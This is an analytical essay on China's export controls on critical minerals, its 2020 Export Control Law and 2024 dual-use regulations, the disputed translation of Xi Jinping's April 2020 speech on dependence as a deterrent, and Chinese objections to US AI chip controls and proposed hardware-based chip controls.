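# China's Export Controls on Critical Minerals and Its Objections to Hardware-Based Controls on AI Chips

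## Export controls, chokepoints and hardware-based controls

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, technology or services abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. Most export controls concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines used to make them. China has built its own export control system since 2020 and has applied it to gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths, minerals for which it refines most of the world's supply.

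Chinese officials condemn the American controls as an abuse of supply chains. They also object to proposals for hardware-based controls, which are functions in or attached to a chip that let someone other than its user verify, limit or stop its use. The Chinese government itself now decides, licence by licence, which foreign factories may buy China's minerals.

### How an export licence works

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to a government office, which can grant the application, refuse it, attach conditions or delay a decision. In the United States, the office for dual-use items is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In China, it is the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

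BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide to the American Export Administration Regulations, sets out the facts that decide whether an exporter needs a licence, mainly what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An American laser maker, for instance, first looks up the laser in an official catalogue of controlled goods, then checks the entry against the destination. The laser might need a licence for China but not for Canada. If the laser isn't listed, the maker still has to consider the buyer, because the prohibitions on certain end users and end uses also apply to unlisted goods. An end-use control is a licence condition that depends on what the buyer will do with the item.

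Export controls are fairly simple when the goods start out in the country that controls them. But China and the United States have also written extraterritorial rules, which govern what foreign companies do outside the regulating country's borders. There are two main types, and the American versions appear in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

Under a de minimis rule, a state's export controls apply to a foreign-made product once controlled content from that state exceeds a set share of the product's value. The usual American threshold is 25%. A $1 million machine built in Korea for a customer in Vietnam therefore falls under American rules if it contains $300,000 of controlled American parts, but normally does not if it contains $200,000. The threshold is 10% for the most heavily sanctioned destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and some goods have no threshold,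 so any controlled American content brings them under the rules. For example, a single controlled American chip is enough for certain chipmaking machines bound for China, unless an exclusion applies.

Under a foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made product falls under a state's export controls because it was made with that state's technology. The de minimis rule does not cover an AI chip made in Taiwan with no American parts, but the chip can still fall under American controls if the factory relies on equipment that is itself the product of American technology. BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine may be enough. The advanced computing version of the rule covers listed AI chips shipped anywhere in the world.

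Both rules bring a product under the state's jurisdiction, but they don't in themselves require the exporter to get a licence. That still depends on the same facts about the item, destination, user and use. China adopted both kinds of rule for rare earths in October 2025, with a value threshold of 0.1%, and suspended them the next month.

### How dependence becomes power

Supply-chain leverage is the power to influence others by cutting off, or threatening to cut off, something they depend on. The most influential account of it, *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), argues that global economic networks tend to run through a few central hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. The state can deny adversaries access to the network, which the paper calls the "chokepoint effect". It can also gather valuable information from what passes through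 the hub, which the paper calls the "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which a guard can watch every cell.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance, and it later joined European governments in pushing Iranian banks off the system. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage. A state may get what it wants by making a threat, without ever carrying it out.

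In Farrell and Newman's account, a state needs both a hub on its territory and domestic institutions that can use it. China refined most of the world's rare earths long before it had a general export control law, and much of what it has done since 2020 amounts to building those institutions.

The theory was built on bank messages and the internet, but its information side applies to metals better than one might expect, because officials learn from licence applications who is buying, how much and for what. Sanderson (2026), writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, finds that China uses dual-use licensing to seek "full control and visibility" over production and exports of certain rare earths. The denial side also applies, but buyers can adapt to a loss of supply. A carmaker can stockpile magnets, which is impossible with access to a payment system, and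 it can also use fewer of them or find another supplier. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its total rare-earth demand by 30%, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy and mineral supply. Leverage over goods therefore weakens as buyers adapt, and its value depends on how quickly they can do so.

### The chip chokepoint

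A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain performed by only a few suppliers, whom buyers cannot quickly replace. Advanced chipmaking has several, in the Netherlands, Japan, the United States and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also names Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. KLA makes inspection instruments, and the rest supply other processing tools. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, uses these companies' tools to manufacture most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs for AI.

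No single government has authority over the whole chip supply chain. The United States can license what Applied Materials sells, but it can control a factory in Taiwan or a Dutch machine only through its allies' cooperation or extraterritorial rules. Those rules are effective because suppliers depend on one another across borders. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns.

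### The mineral chokepoint

China's position is more concentrated because most of the refining plants are in China, under one licensing authority. Other countries depend on China more for refining than for mining. According to the IEA, China accounts for over 90% of the refined supply of each of gallium, graphite and rare earths.

Gallium is the most lopsided case, with China making an estimated 99% of the world's primary low-purity supply in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele 2026), one of the US Geological Survey's annual mineral summaries. Most processors are made of silicon, but gallium compounds work better in radar, radio transmitters and lasers. Chips account for 73% of American gallium consumption, and their uses include high-performance computers and defence equipment. Schnebele reports that gallium has no effective substitute in many of the defence uses. The United States imported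 only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. A higher price does not quickly bring much new supply, because gallium is a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, and no smelter will process far more ore just for the traces of gallium in it.

China's share of germanium production is harder to estimate. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), also written for the US Geological Survey, names China as the leading producer but gives no world share, because most producers do not publish their output. Business Standard (2025), an Indian newspaper, reported that China has more than 75% of refining capacity, which is plausible but based on less data than the gallium figure. Germanium is used in optical fibre for data networks, lenses for infrared systems (including military ones) and solar cells for satellites. Some chipmaking processes use it as a gas.

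Graphite matters mainly for batteries, where it forms the anode, the electrode that stores lithium while the battery is charged. It is also used in steelmaking and some defence materials. Stewart (2026) estimates in *Graphite (Natural)* that China mined about 82% of the world's natural graphite in 2025. This is lower than the IEA's figure of over 90% because it covers only mining, not refining, which turns graphite into battery material.

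Rare earths are 17 metals so chemically similar that they are difficult to separate. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. Neodymium and praseodymium make the magnets strong, and small additions of dysprosium and terbium improve their performance. The magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines, data centres and weapons, and in the motors that position silicon wafers inside lithography machines.

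China's share of the rare earth magnet supply chain grows with each step. The IEA reports that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, the main high-performance type. Its share of magnet making was around 50% in 2005. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) puts China's mining of all rare earths at 270,000 of 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or a little under 70%. Much of the ore from new mines elsewhere would still have to go to China for processing. By 2035, announced projects outside China could mine just over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, but the IEA counts planned refining capacity of less than 40,000 tonnes, and capacity for metals, alloys and magnets of only about 18,000.

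China's leverage comes from using export licences to withhold supply, not from raising prices. Buyers can absorb large price increases because these minerals are cheap relative to the products they go into. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, and European buyers have been paying around five times the Chinese domestic price for gallium. But if a carmaker cannot get magnets for its motors, it cannot finish its cars, however much it is willing to pay.

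### American chip controls since 2022

The United States used its own chokepoint first. In October 2022 it blocked the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and in October 2023 it closed loopholes in those rules. CSIS describes a deliberate sequence of controls, first on the chips, then on the tools and software to make chips, then on the components China would need to build the tools. In December 2024 BIS added further foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. Policy partly reversed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Licensing changes in January 2026 reopened a path for those sales, according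 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. By November 2026 policy had tightened again. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new Commerce Department rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. McQue (2026) explains in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the rule targets Chinese companies' practice of using over the internet the chips that they cannot buy.

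### Controls inside the chip

Remote access exposes a weakness in export licensing. Officials decide whether to license a chip before it leaves, then depend on paperwork, inspections and tips to learn where it went and who is using it. A smuggled chip works as well as any other. Hardware-based controls would build the licence's terms into the chip. Proposals for these controls often combine functions that confer very different powers.

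Location verification, the mildest hardware-based control, checks whether a chip is in the country where it is licensed to be. In one design, a server at a known position sends the chip a query, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds of the query means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This can be enough to rule out a country, but not to find the chip's exact location. The check does not disable the chip, so any penalty for failing it has to be imposed separately.

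A second function keeps a chip's use within limits set by someone else. For example, a cap on the speed of its links to other chips would make it hard to join thousands of chips into a cluster for training a large AI model. Alternatively, the chip might need a digital permit that covers a certain amount of computing and then expires.

Remote shut-off, often called a kill switch, allows someone to disable a chip after the buyer has installed it. Limits on use can have the same effect. If a chip needs a new permit every month, whoever issues the permits can stop it by withholding the next one, without a shut-off command. Tracking and shut-off both featured in China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip.

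In Farrell and Newman's terms, location verification falls under the panopticon effect, while use limits and shut-off fall under the chokepoint effect. Use limits and shut-off would also extend the chokepoint effect to chips that have already been sold. When a government refuses to license new chips, data centres can keep using the ones they have, but a shut-off function would put those at risk too. China can withhold future shipments of magnets but has no comparable way to disable magnets already installed in motors. A Chinese official could therefore defend mineral licensing and still object in good faith to a shut-off function.

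That defence applies less easily to China's complaints about American export controls in general, because those controls rely on the same licences and extraterritorial rules that China has since adopted. If China rejects supply-chain leverage in principle, its own controls should be narrow and unrelated to political disputes. If it mainly resents American control over things it needs, it has reason to build the same instruments, and it might tolerate even hardware-based controls if it shared control over them.

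## Xi Jinping's 2020 speech on dependence as a deterrent

In a speech on 10 April 2020, two and a half years before the American chip controls of October 2022, Xi Jinping argued for making foreign industry more dependent on China. He was addressing the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that steers economic policy. *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (Xi, 2020) is mostly about recovering from Covid-19, with long passages on consumer spending, cities, ecology and public health. Foreign analysts still quote one sentence from its short passage on supply chains, often in a translation that its publisher withdrew within a week.

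The Party journal Qiushi printed the speech on 31 October 2020, according to the citation accompanying the CSIS translation. Bloomberg's *China's Xi wants to diversify supply chains amid US curbs* (2020) noted that the journal gave no reason for waiting more than six months. The delay may mean little, because Qiushi also waited until 30 April 2026 to print the speech on the next five-year plan that Xi (2026) gave to provincial and ministerial leaders on 20 January.

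### The two instructions

During the pandemic, China had raised its mask production from 10 million a day at the end of January to 500 million a day by the time Xi spoke. He credited the increase to China's complete range of industries and the state's ability to mobilise them. But he said the pandemic had also exposed hidden risks in China's supply chains, and he wanted at least one alternative source for every important product.

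He then gave two instructions, which translate literally from Chinese as "lengthen the long boards" and "fill in the short boards". The image comes from a wooden barrel, which can hold water only up to the height of its shortest board.

The long boards are the industries in which China already leads, and Xi named high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He told officials to extend China's lead in them, to develop "assassin's mace" technologies (a Chinese expression for a trump card) and to tighten the dependence of international production chains on China. The short boards are the areas of national security in which China relies on foreigners. Xi wanted a domestic supply system in these areas that could run on its own at critical moments, so that the economy would keep working in extreme situations.

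Xi did not set out a plan for mineral controls in the speech. He did not mention rare earths, gallium or graphite, and he referred to minerals only once, as an example of the resources that China's factories import. The instruction does apply indirectly to graphite and rare earths, because they are used in the batteries and wind turbines that count as "new energy".

In an essay published in June 2020, before the speech was public, Gewirtz (2020) had already identified both aims from Xi's earlier statements and China's conduct. According to Gewirtz, Xi's first priority was to make China more resilient to the risks of interdependence, and his second, "lesser but still significant", was to make interdependence more useful as a tool of coercion. Gewirtz traces much of the urgency to 2018, when the United States banned its companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm that got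 about a quarter of its components from American suppliers. President Trump later lifted the ban, but Chinese officials had seen how quickly an American decision could cripple a large company.

### The disputed sentence

Xi ended the first instruction by saying that other countries' dependence on China would serve as a deterrent, but the CSIS and official English translations differ on who would cut off supply. In the CSIS translation, China would form "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". In the official version, which Qiushi's English edition published in January 2021 (Xi, 2021), China would develop an "effective deterrent against attempts by other countries to sever our supply chains".

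Xi's original Chinese is 形成对外方人为断供的强有力反制和威慑能力. Word by word, this is "form", "towards", "foreign side", "deliberate", "supply cut-off", a linking particle, "powerful", "countermeasure and deterrence", "capability". The phrase is difficult because 对, translated here as "towards", can also mean "to" or "against". If it belongs with "supply cut-off", foreigners lose their supply. Chinese newspapers use the same construction when they write about cutting off supply to Huawei. If it belongs with "countermeasure and deterrence", China's capability is directed against a cut-off by the foreign side.

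The second reading fairly clearly fits the grammar better. Chinese usually puts the thing being countered between 对 and 的反制, and the only candidate here is a cut-off by the foreign side. On the first reading, Xi would be describing a countermeasure without saying what it countered. The word for "deliberate", 人为, literally means "man-made" and suggests something contrived, which would be an odd way for a leader to describe his own policy. The second reading also fits the history, because in April 2020 the obvious examples of deliberate cut-offs were American measures against ZTE and Huawei.

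Translators soon accepted this reading. The CSIS wording seems to have originated with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Both versions open with the same misprint, "meanings" for "meetings", so they are almost certainly the same translation. CSET published its version on 10 November 2020 and corrected the sentence six days later, after readers objected. Moon of Alabama's *Lost In Translations* (2021), a post on a blog fiercely critical of American foreign policy, reproduces the correction note in full. In it, CSET calls its first wording misleading and says that the Chinese text "strongly implies" a capability aimed at countries that might halt exports to China. Bloomberg's reporters had read the line that way from the start, and their report, as carried by the South African news site TechCentral, described China's position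 in industrial chains as a deterrent to outsiders cutting off supply.

Xi spoke of tightening foreign production chains' dependence on China, but the official English translation refers to China deepening its "involvement in global industrial chains". It also omits the word "countermeasure". Its readers learn that China wants to deter cut-offs, but not that it means to use other countries' dependence as the deterrent or that it intends to be able to retaliate. The CSIS translation conveys the point about dependence better but gets wrong who cuts off whom.

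The correction matters less than either side tends to suggest. It affects when China would cut off supply, but China needs the same capability on either reading. CSET explains in its own note that the deterrent works because China could deprive the other country of vital imports. A German factory that depends on Chinese magnets is equally exposed whether Beijing describes its power over the supply as a weapon or a deterrent.

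Some writers thought to have been misled by the mistranslation had understood Xi's point. Moon of Alabama accuses a Wall Street Journal columnist of being misled, but the column describes China as threatening to cut off foreign customers "to deter aggression", which is close to the corrected meaning. In February 2025, The Economist's *Xi Jinping swings his assassin's mace of economic warfare* still quoted the withdrawn wording, but added that China would use this power if foreigners imposed sanctions.

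Leaving out the condition altogether is a worse distortion. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that Xi aimed to form "a counterattack and deterrence against other countries" and called this "a very literal translation". The translation omits the words for a deliberate supply cut-off, which is what China would be responding to.

### Opposing weaponization while building leverage

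Later in the same speech, Xi called for protecting supply chains as global public goods and said China must "resolutely oppose" their politicization and weaponization. He wanted Chinese trade negotiators to seek international rules that would keep non-economic considerations out of supply chains. CSET notes in the introduction to its translation that Xi criticized other countries for politicizing and weaponizing supply chains despite his own plans to make them dependent on China.

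The two positions are compatible if "weaponization" means cutting off supply first, because a government can condemn that and still keep the means to retaliate. Chinese officials use "countermeasure" for a restriction they present as a response to another state's wrongful restriction. On this view, refusing to ship magnets could be weaponization or a legitimate countermeasure, depending on what the other country had done first.

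*The Weaponization and Counter-Weaponization of Commodity Trade between States* (Chen, 2023) makes a similar distinction. Chen, a professor at Peking University, takes up Farrell and Newman's theory and argues that governments weaponize trade in physical goods more often than payment systems or the internet, and that China is among the victims. His "counter-weaponization" consists mainly of finding weak points and reducing risk in advance, which corresponds to Xi's second instruction. Chen's summary of the argument does not call for making other countries more dependent.

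An opinion piece on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the state-run Global Times, comes closer to the first. Its author, writing during the car industry's chip shortage, promises that China will not use its supply chains to attack others, then calls for a system for retaliating against those who attack it. The examples include the unreliable entity list, which bars foreign companies from trade or investment with China for harming its interests or cutting off Chinese firms, and China's sanctions on American companies that sell arms to Taiwan. Those arms sales do not cut off anything that China buys, so the second example goes well beyond the threat that Xi described. This is one commentator's view, but it shows how easily the idea of retaliation can be broadened. Xi did not say who would decide whether a foreign restriction was wrongful, and in practice each government decides for itself.

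Moon of Alabama compares Xi's idea to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because neither would survive the response. The comparison fits the first instruction but not the two together, because mutual deterrence requires both sides to remain vulnerable and Xi also told officials to remove China's vulnerabilities. If they succeeded completely, China could still cut others off but would have much less to fear from retaliation.

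This doesn't prove that Xi wanted to coerce anyone. A government interested only in deterrence would also try to fix its own weak points, but a government planning coercion would give the same two instructions. *Xi Jinping in His Own Words* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that "the balance of dependence" will increasingly decide the contest between China and the democracies.

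### Later statements

The speech contributed to "dual circulation", Chinese leaders' name for a strategy of relying mainly on domestic demand while continuing to trade with the world. Bishop (2020), in *Xi's April speech*, finds the beginnings of the strategy in the text and notes that the leadership first presented the strategy publicly in May 2020. A Jamestown Foundation (2020) analysis adds that the drive for self-sufficiency began several years before the trade war with the United States, so it cannot be only a response to American pressure.

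The instruction to reduce China's own dependence recurs often in later official statements. In December 2020, the leadership's annual economic meeting made supply-chain autonomy and "stranglehold" technologies a task for the following year, according to Global Times' *China aims for more supply chain autonomy in 2021* (2020). The full outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, covers the subject at greater length. It devotes an entire part to technological self-reliance, including a chapter on original innovation and breakthroughs in core technologies.

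Deterrence through foreign dependence is harder to find in the outline. The headings in its parts on industry, technology and trade do not mention it, although headings would be an unlikely place for it. The plan's wording also needs to be read as carefully as the 2020 speech. CSET (2025) produced its own annotated translation of the Party's October 2025 proposal for the plan because its translation manager thought the official English version glossed over much of the nuance.

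Matthew Johnson (2025), in *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*, reads the 15th Five-Year Plan as a doctrine of "strategic endurance", meant to help China sustain a long confrontation with the United States through central control of capital, industry and information. If Johnson is right, the emphasis has moved from deterring a supply cut-off towards surviving one. The two aims still support each other, because a country's threat to retaliate is more credible if it can withstand further retaliation.

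When they address foreigners, Chinese leaders mostly repeat the other half of the 2020 speech. In April 2022, according to investingLive's *Chinese President Xi says cutting off supply & pressure tactics* (2022), Xi said that decoupling, cutting off supply and pressure tactics would not work for any country, and he opposed "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for extraterritorial rules. In June 2026, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned a supply-chain expo in Beijing that unilateralism and protectionism were raising the risk of fragmentation. Treasury & Risk's *China warns of fragmented supply chains as trade tensions grow* (2026) reported the warning alongside China's own rare-earth restrictions of the previous year, which it called retaliation for Trump's tariffs. A tariff makes Chinese goods more expensive to import but does not cut off China's supplies, so by that account China was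 responding to a different kind of measure from the supply cutoffs Xi named in 2020.

### From speech to policy

Xi's sentence is good evidence that China's leadership saw other countries' dependence on China as a deterrent by April 2020, but much weaker evidence for any particular control. Xi did not mention export licences, set a threshold for retaliation or say which goods China might withhold. Outsiders have only the text the Party chose to print, so they cannot know what else the commission discussed.

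Relying on a few translated phrases has misled governments before. In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston shows that a November 2020 State Department study based its conclusions about China's long-term intentions partly on a poor translation of another Xi speech and took key phrases out of context.

China's conduct before 2020 gives some reason to doubt the defensive reading of Xi's speech. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China used access to its domestic market to punish it, although South Korea had not cut off any Chinese supplies. Gewirtz puts the cost to the South Korean economy at about $15.6 billion. China was therefore already using economic dependence in disputes unrelated to supply chains before Xi justified building more of it as a way to deter cut-offs.

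China had no general law under which it could apply this idea through export licensing until 17 October 2020, when its legislature passed one. Qiushi published the speech two weeks later. One article of the law allows reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China.

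## The 2020 Export Control Law and the 2024 dual-use regulations

The Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It has only 49 articles, and the State Council, China's cabinet, supplied many of the details in its 2024 regulations on dual-use items. Together the two texts let MOFCOM license exports, check on foreign users, blacklist buyers and apply Chinese controls to some goods made abroad. MOFCOM's first draft of the law, in 2017, included a version of that last power. The next draft left it out, and the 2024 regulations restored it.

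### The rules before 2020

China began writing export control rules in the 1990s, mainly to meet its commitments against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *China's First Export Control Law* (China Justice Observer, 2020) counts six sets of regulations, covering chemicals, military products, nuclear products, dual-use nuclear products, missiles and dual-use biological products. All ranked below statutes. According to a note by the law firm Covington, *China Releases Draft Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2017), MOFCOM said the rules should be replaced because they had weak legal authority, the most recent dated from 2007, and they did not support enforcement in practice.

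*China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024), from a newsletter on Chinese trade and technology policy, treats 2020 as a turning point because the new law put national security ahead of non-proliferation. The Foreign Trade Law has since moved in the same direction. Its purpose clause used to concern only trade and the economy, but the version in force since March 2026 adds the protection of China's sovereignty, security and development interests, as Wei (2025) shows in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*.

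### How the drafts changed

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) started drafting the law in 2016 on the State Council's instructions, according to Steptoe's *China's First Export Control Statute May Be Around the Corner*. It published a draft for comment in June 2017 (Ministry of Commerce, 2017). The draft would have applied beyond China's borders. It included a de minimis rule for foreign products with controlled Chinese content, but did not set the threshold. Article 9 would have let China take "corresponding measures" against any country that applied discriminatory export controls to it. Another article would have allowed controls on any goods in wartime or in "urgent situations concerning international relations".

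German industry strongly criticised this draft. The next one, published on 28 December 2019, dropped both the de minimis rule and the retaliation clause. In *China's Export Control* (2020), the German industry federation BDI found it much closer to international standards. In *China New Draft Export Control Law* (2020), the Chinese lawyer Deming Zhao read the deletions as self-restraint during a trade war. Zhao also thought it sensible to drop the rule on foreign-made goods, which would have been hard to enforce and might have put foreign buyers off Chinese materials. But Zhao warned that some of the deleted content might reappear in the law's implementing regulations.

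*China's New Export Control Law* (Zhao, Kang and Yin, 2020), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Fangda, notes that the retaliation clause was missing from both drafts that the legislature considered. It returned, in stronger form, only in the final text. The second draft still lacked the clause when legislators discussed it on 28 June 2020, eleven weeks after Xi's speech on dependence as a deterrent, so the speech alone probably does not explain the clause's return. American pressure was also growing. The United States had extended its foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei in May 2020, and by the autumn the two governments were in dispute over TikTok. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) describes the late additions on retaliation and conduct abroad as an apparent counterweight to American export controls.

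### What needs a licence

Article 2 of the National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of China* (2020) covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items and any other goods, technology or services related to national security and interests. Under the article, a controlled item is exported when someone sends it out of China or provides it to a foreigner, even if it never crosses a border. A Chinese engineer who hands controlled drawings to a German colleague in Shanghai is exporting them. Zhao, Kang and Yin note that a similar American rule generally applies to technology and source code, whereas the Chinese rule applies to every controlled item. Hong Kong counts as outside the border, so sending a controlled item there from Shenzhen is also an export.

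An exporter needs a licence for anything on the government's published list of controlled items. For almost four years, however, China had no unified list of dual-use items, as CISTEC (2024), a Japanese organisation specialising in trade controls, noted when the new regulations appeared. MOFCOM published one in November 2024, two weeks before the regulations took effect.

Officials can also control goods that are not on the list. Under Article 9 they may, with the State Council's approval, impose a temporary control for up to two years, and then end it, extend it or add the goods to the list. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) allows no more than two extensions, so a temporary control can last up to six years. In a lawyers' commentary on the regulations, Zhao and Jin (2024) list six groups of products that MOFCOM brought under temporary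 control that year, including antimony, gas turbine equipment and spacesuit visors.

Article 12 contains a catch-all clause. An exporter must apply for a licence to sell an unlisted product if it knows, should know or has been told by officials that the product may endanger national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. China's earlier catch-all clause covered only weapons of mass destruction. "National interests" is a much wider category, and the law does not define it. Deming Zhao had asked the legislature to leave the phrase out of the law's aims, arguing that it was hard to see what interests export controls could advance besides security, but the legislature kept it. An exporter therefore cannot be sure that an unlisted product is free of controls, and MOFCOM can require a licence by notifying the company.

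Controls can also depend on the destination. Article 8 allows officials to rate countries by risk, and Article 10 allows them to ban exports of a controlled item to a particular country, organisation or person. According to CISTEC's comparison of the 2022 draft regulations with the final version, the draft would have required officials to consider foreign policy and each country's cooperation with China on export controls when setting the rating. The final version omits both but adds "other factors that need to be considered", which could easily include them.

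MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on an application for a dual-use item. Time spent on expert advice or on-site checks does not count towards the limit, and the limit does not apply when a case is important enough to go to the State Council. MOFCOM can therefore delay a shipment for months without breaking its own rules. The 2022 draft would have required it to give reasons for a refusal, but the final regulations require only a written notice. Article 41 of the law allows the exporter to ask for an administrative review, whose result is final. Neither the law nor the regulations give the foreign factory waiting for the material, which is not the applicant, a clear way to challenge the decision.

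### Checks on foreign users

Under Articles 15 and 16, the exporter must submit a certificate stating who will use the item and for what, and the end user must promise not to change that use or pass the item on without official consent. Exporters and importers must report any sign that the end user is about to do either. Since December 2024, exporters have also had to report when the goods arrive and how the buyer installs and uses them. China is trying to use this paperwork to get some of the information about its exports that location verification would give about chips.

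Article 17 provides for checks on end users. Zhao, Kang and Yin think these can include site visits abroad, but that China would first need an agreement with the other country. Similarly, Article 38 of the regulations bars Chinese citizens and organisations from accepting a foreign government's export control inspection without MOFCOM's consent. Violators can be fined up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000). When the rule first appeared in the 2022 draft, CISTEC warned that it could leave companies in China facing conflicting demands from MOFCOM and BIS, which checks how foreign buyers use American goods.

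China can consistently seek to inspect foreign factories while restricting inspections at home, as long as both depend on the host government's consent. Hardware-based controls are harder to fit into this arrangement. A chip that reported its location to a foreign server would give another government some of the information it now seeks through inspections, without sending an official to China or asking MOFCOM for permission.

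### The watch list and the control list

The 2024 regulations created a watch list for importers and end users that do not cooperate with checks. MOFCOM may list a company if it misses the deadline for providing evidence and MOFCOM therefore cannot verify where the goods went. Chinese companies can still sell to a listed company, but they need a separate licence for each sale, must submit a risk assessment and no longer benefit from the 45-day limit. A listed company can get off the list by cooperating and showing that it has not diverted the goods.

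The control list is more severe. MOFCOM can prohibit or restrict a listed company's purchases of dual-use items from China, and a Chinese exporter must apply for permission to make an exception. An exporter that breaks this rule faces a fine of 10 to 20 times the value of the illegal business, twice the penalty for exporting without a licence. If the business is worth less than 500,000 yuan, the fine falls within a fixed range instead. The unreliable entity list also covers imports and investment.

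Article 18 allows a company to be put on the control list if it has broken the rules on end users, has used a controlled item for terrorism, or might endanger national security or interests. Deming Zhao pointed out that the last ground does not require the company to have broken any Chinese rule, and compared it with the American Entity List. Under the 2024 regulations, a company can also be listed if another Chinese department has banned or restricted dealings with it and officials consider it a danger to national security and interests. MOFCOM can therefore add export controls to sanctions imposed for political reasons, even if the company has never misused a Chinese product.

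MOFCOM began using the control list in January 2025. By 22 June 2026 it had named 119 organisations in nine notices, according to Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly*, but had suspended or removed some of them. Most of the early targets were American. In October 2025 the list contained 74 American entities and eight from Taiwan, according to a translated essay in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* by Cui Fan, a trade law professor who sits on a MOFCOM advisory group. MOFCOM had not yet published any names from the watch list.

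### Foreigners' liability under Article 44

Article 44 makes organisations and individuals outside China liable if they violate the law's export control rules and thereby endanger China's national security and interests or obstruct its non-proliferation duties. In *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted*, a note from the American firm Pillsbury, Sheng and Xu (2020) interpret the article as expressly applying the law to foreigners abroad and allowing the authorities to investigate them. Zhao, Kang and Yin consider it stronger than the equivalent provision in China's Anti-Monopoly Law because it states that foreigners will bear legal liability.

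Even the conditions for that liability are unclear. The official English translation puts "or" between harm to China's security and obstruction of its international duties, so either would be enough. The Chinese text has only a comma there, which China Justice Observer translates as "and", so both would be required.

A larger difficulty is that Article 44 punishes violations without stating which rules bind a foreigner abroad. End users have to keep their promises, and importers have to report changes. Article 45 extends the law to the "re-export" of controlled items but does not define the term. Most of the fines apply to exporters. A Korean company that resold Chinese graphite against its written promise would have broken the rule on end users' promises, but it is much harder to find a rule against selling its own batteries made with that graphite. In 2020 the clearest threat to a foreign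 company was still the control list, which MOFCOM can enforce by punishing exporters in China.

### What Article 48 means by "abuse"

Article 48 allows China to take reciprocal measures "according to the actual circumstances" against any country or region that endangers China's national security or interests by abusing export controls. As with Xi's speech, the official translation leaves out an important word. The English version has only "counter measures", while the Chinese text describes the measures as 对等 (reciprocal, or on an equal footing), which is the only term in the article that might limit the size of the response.

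The law does not define abuse or specify who decides whether it has happened. It gives the accused country no hearing and does not require China to wait for a ruling from the World Trade Organization or anyone else. The Chinese government, which is also the injured party, makes the decision.

The 2017 draft asked whether a country's export controls were discriminatory, which is a clearer test than the final law's, whether they are an abuse. An outsider can judge discrimination by comparing how a country treats China with how it treats others. China already had this test for trade restrictions in general, in Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *Foreign Trade Law* (2016). Whether a control is an abuse depends on whether the government that imposed it had a good enough reason, and the two sides will rarely agree about that. The change makes little difference to the American chip controls,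 which single out China, so Beijing would consider them both discriminatory and an abuse. It matters more to a third country whose rules treat every destination alike, because China could still call those rules an abuse.

Article 48 allows China to respond only to foreign export controls, so a tariff or an arms sale to Taiwan would not qualify. The foreign control must endanger China's security or interests, and the response must target the country responsible. But the response does not have to be an export control, and Article 48 does not limit its size or duration or require outside review. Cui argues that reciprocal measures need not be "equal in scale" or in amount, because their purpose is to deter further harm. Cui was defending China's October 2025 controls, but the wording allows this reading. If Cui is right, "reciprocal" means that the other country acted first, and it does little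 to limit China's response.

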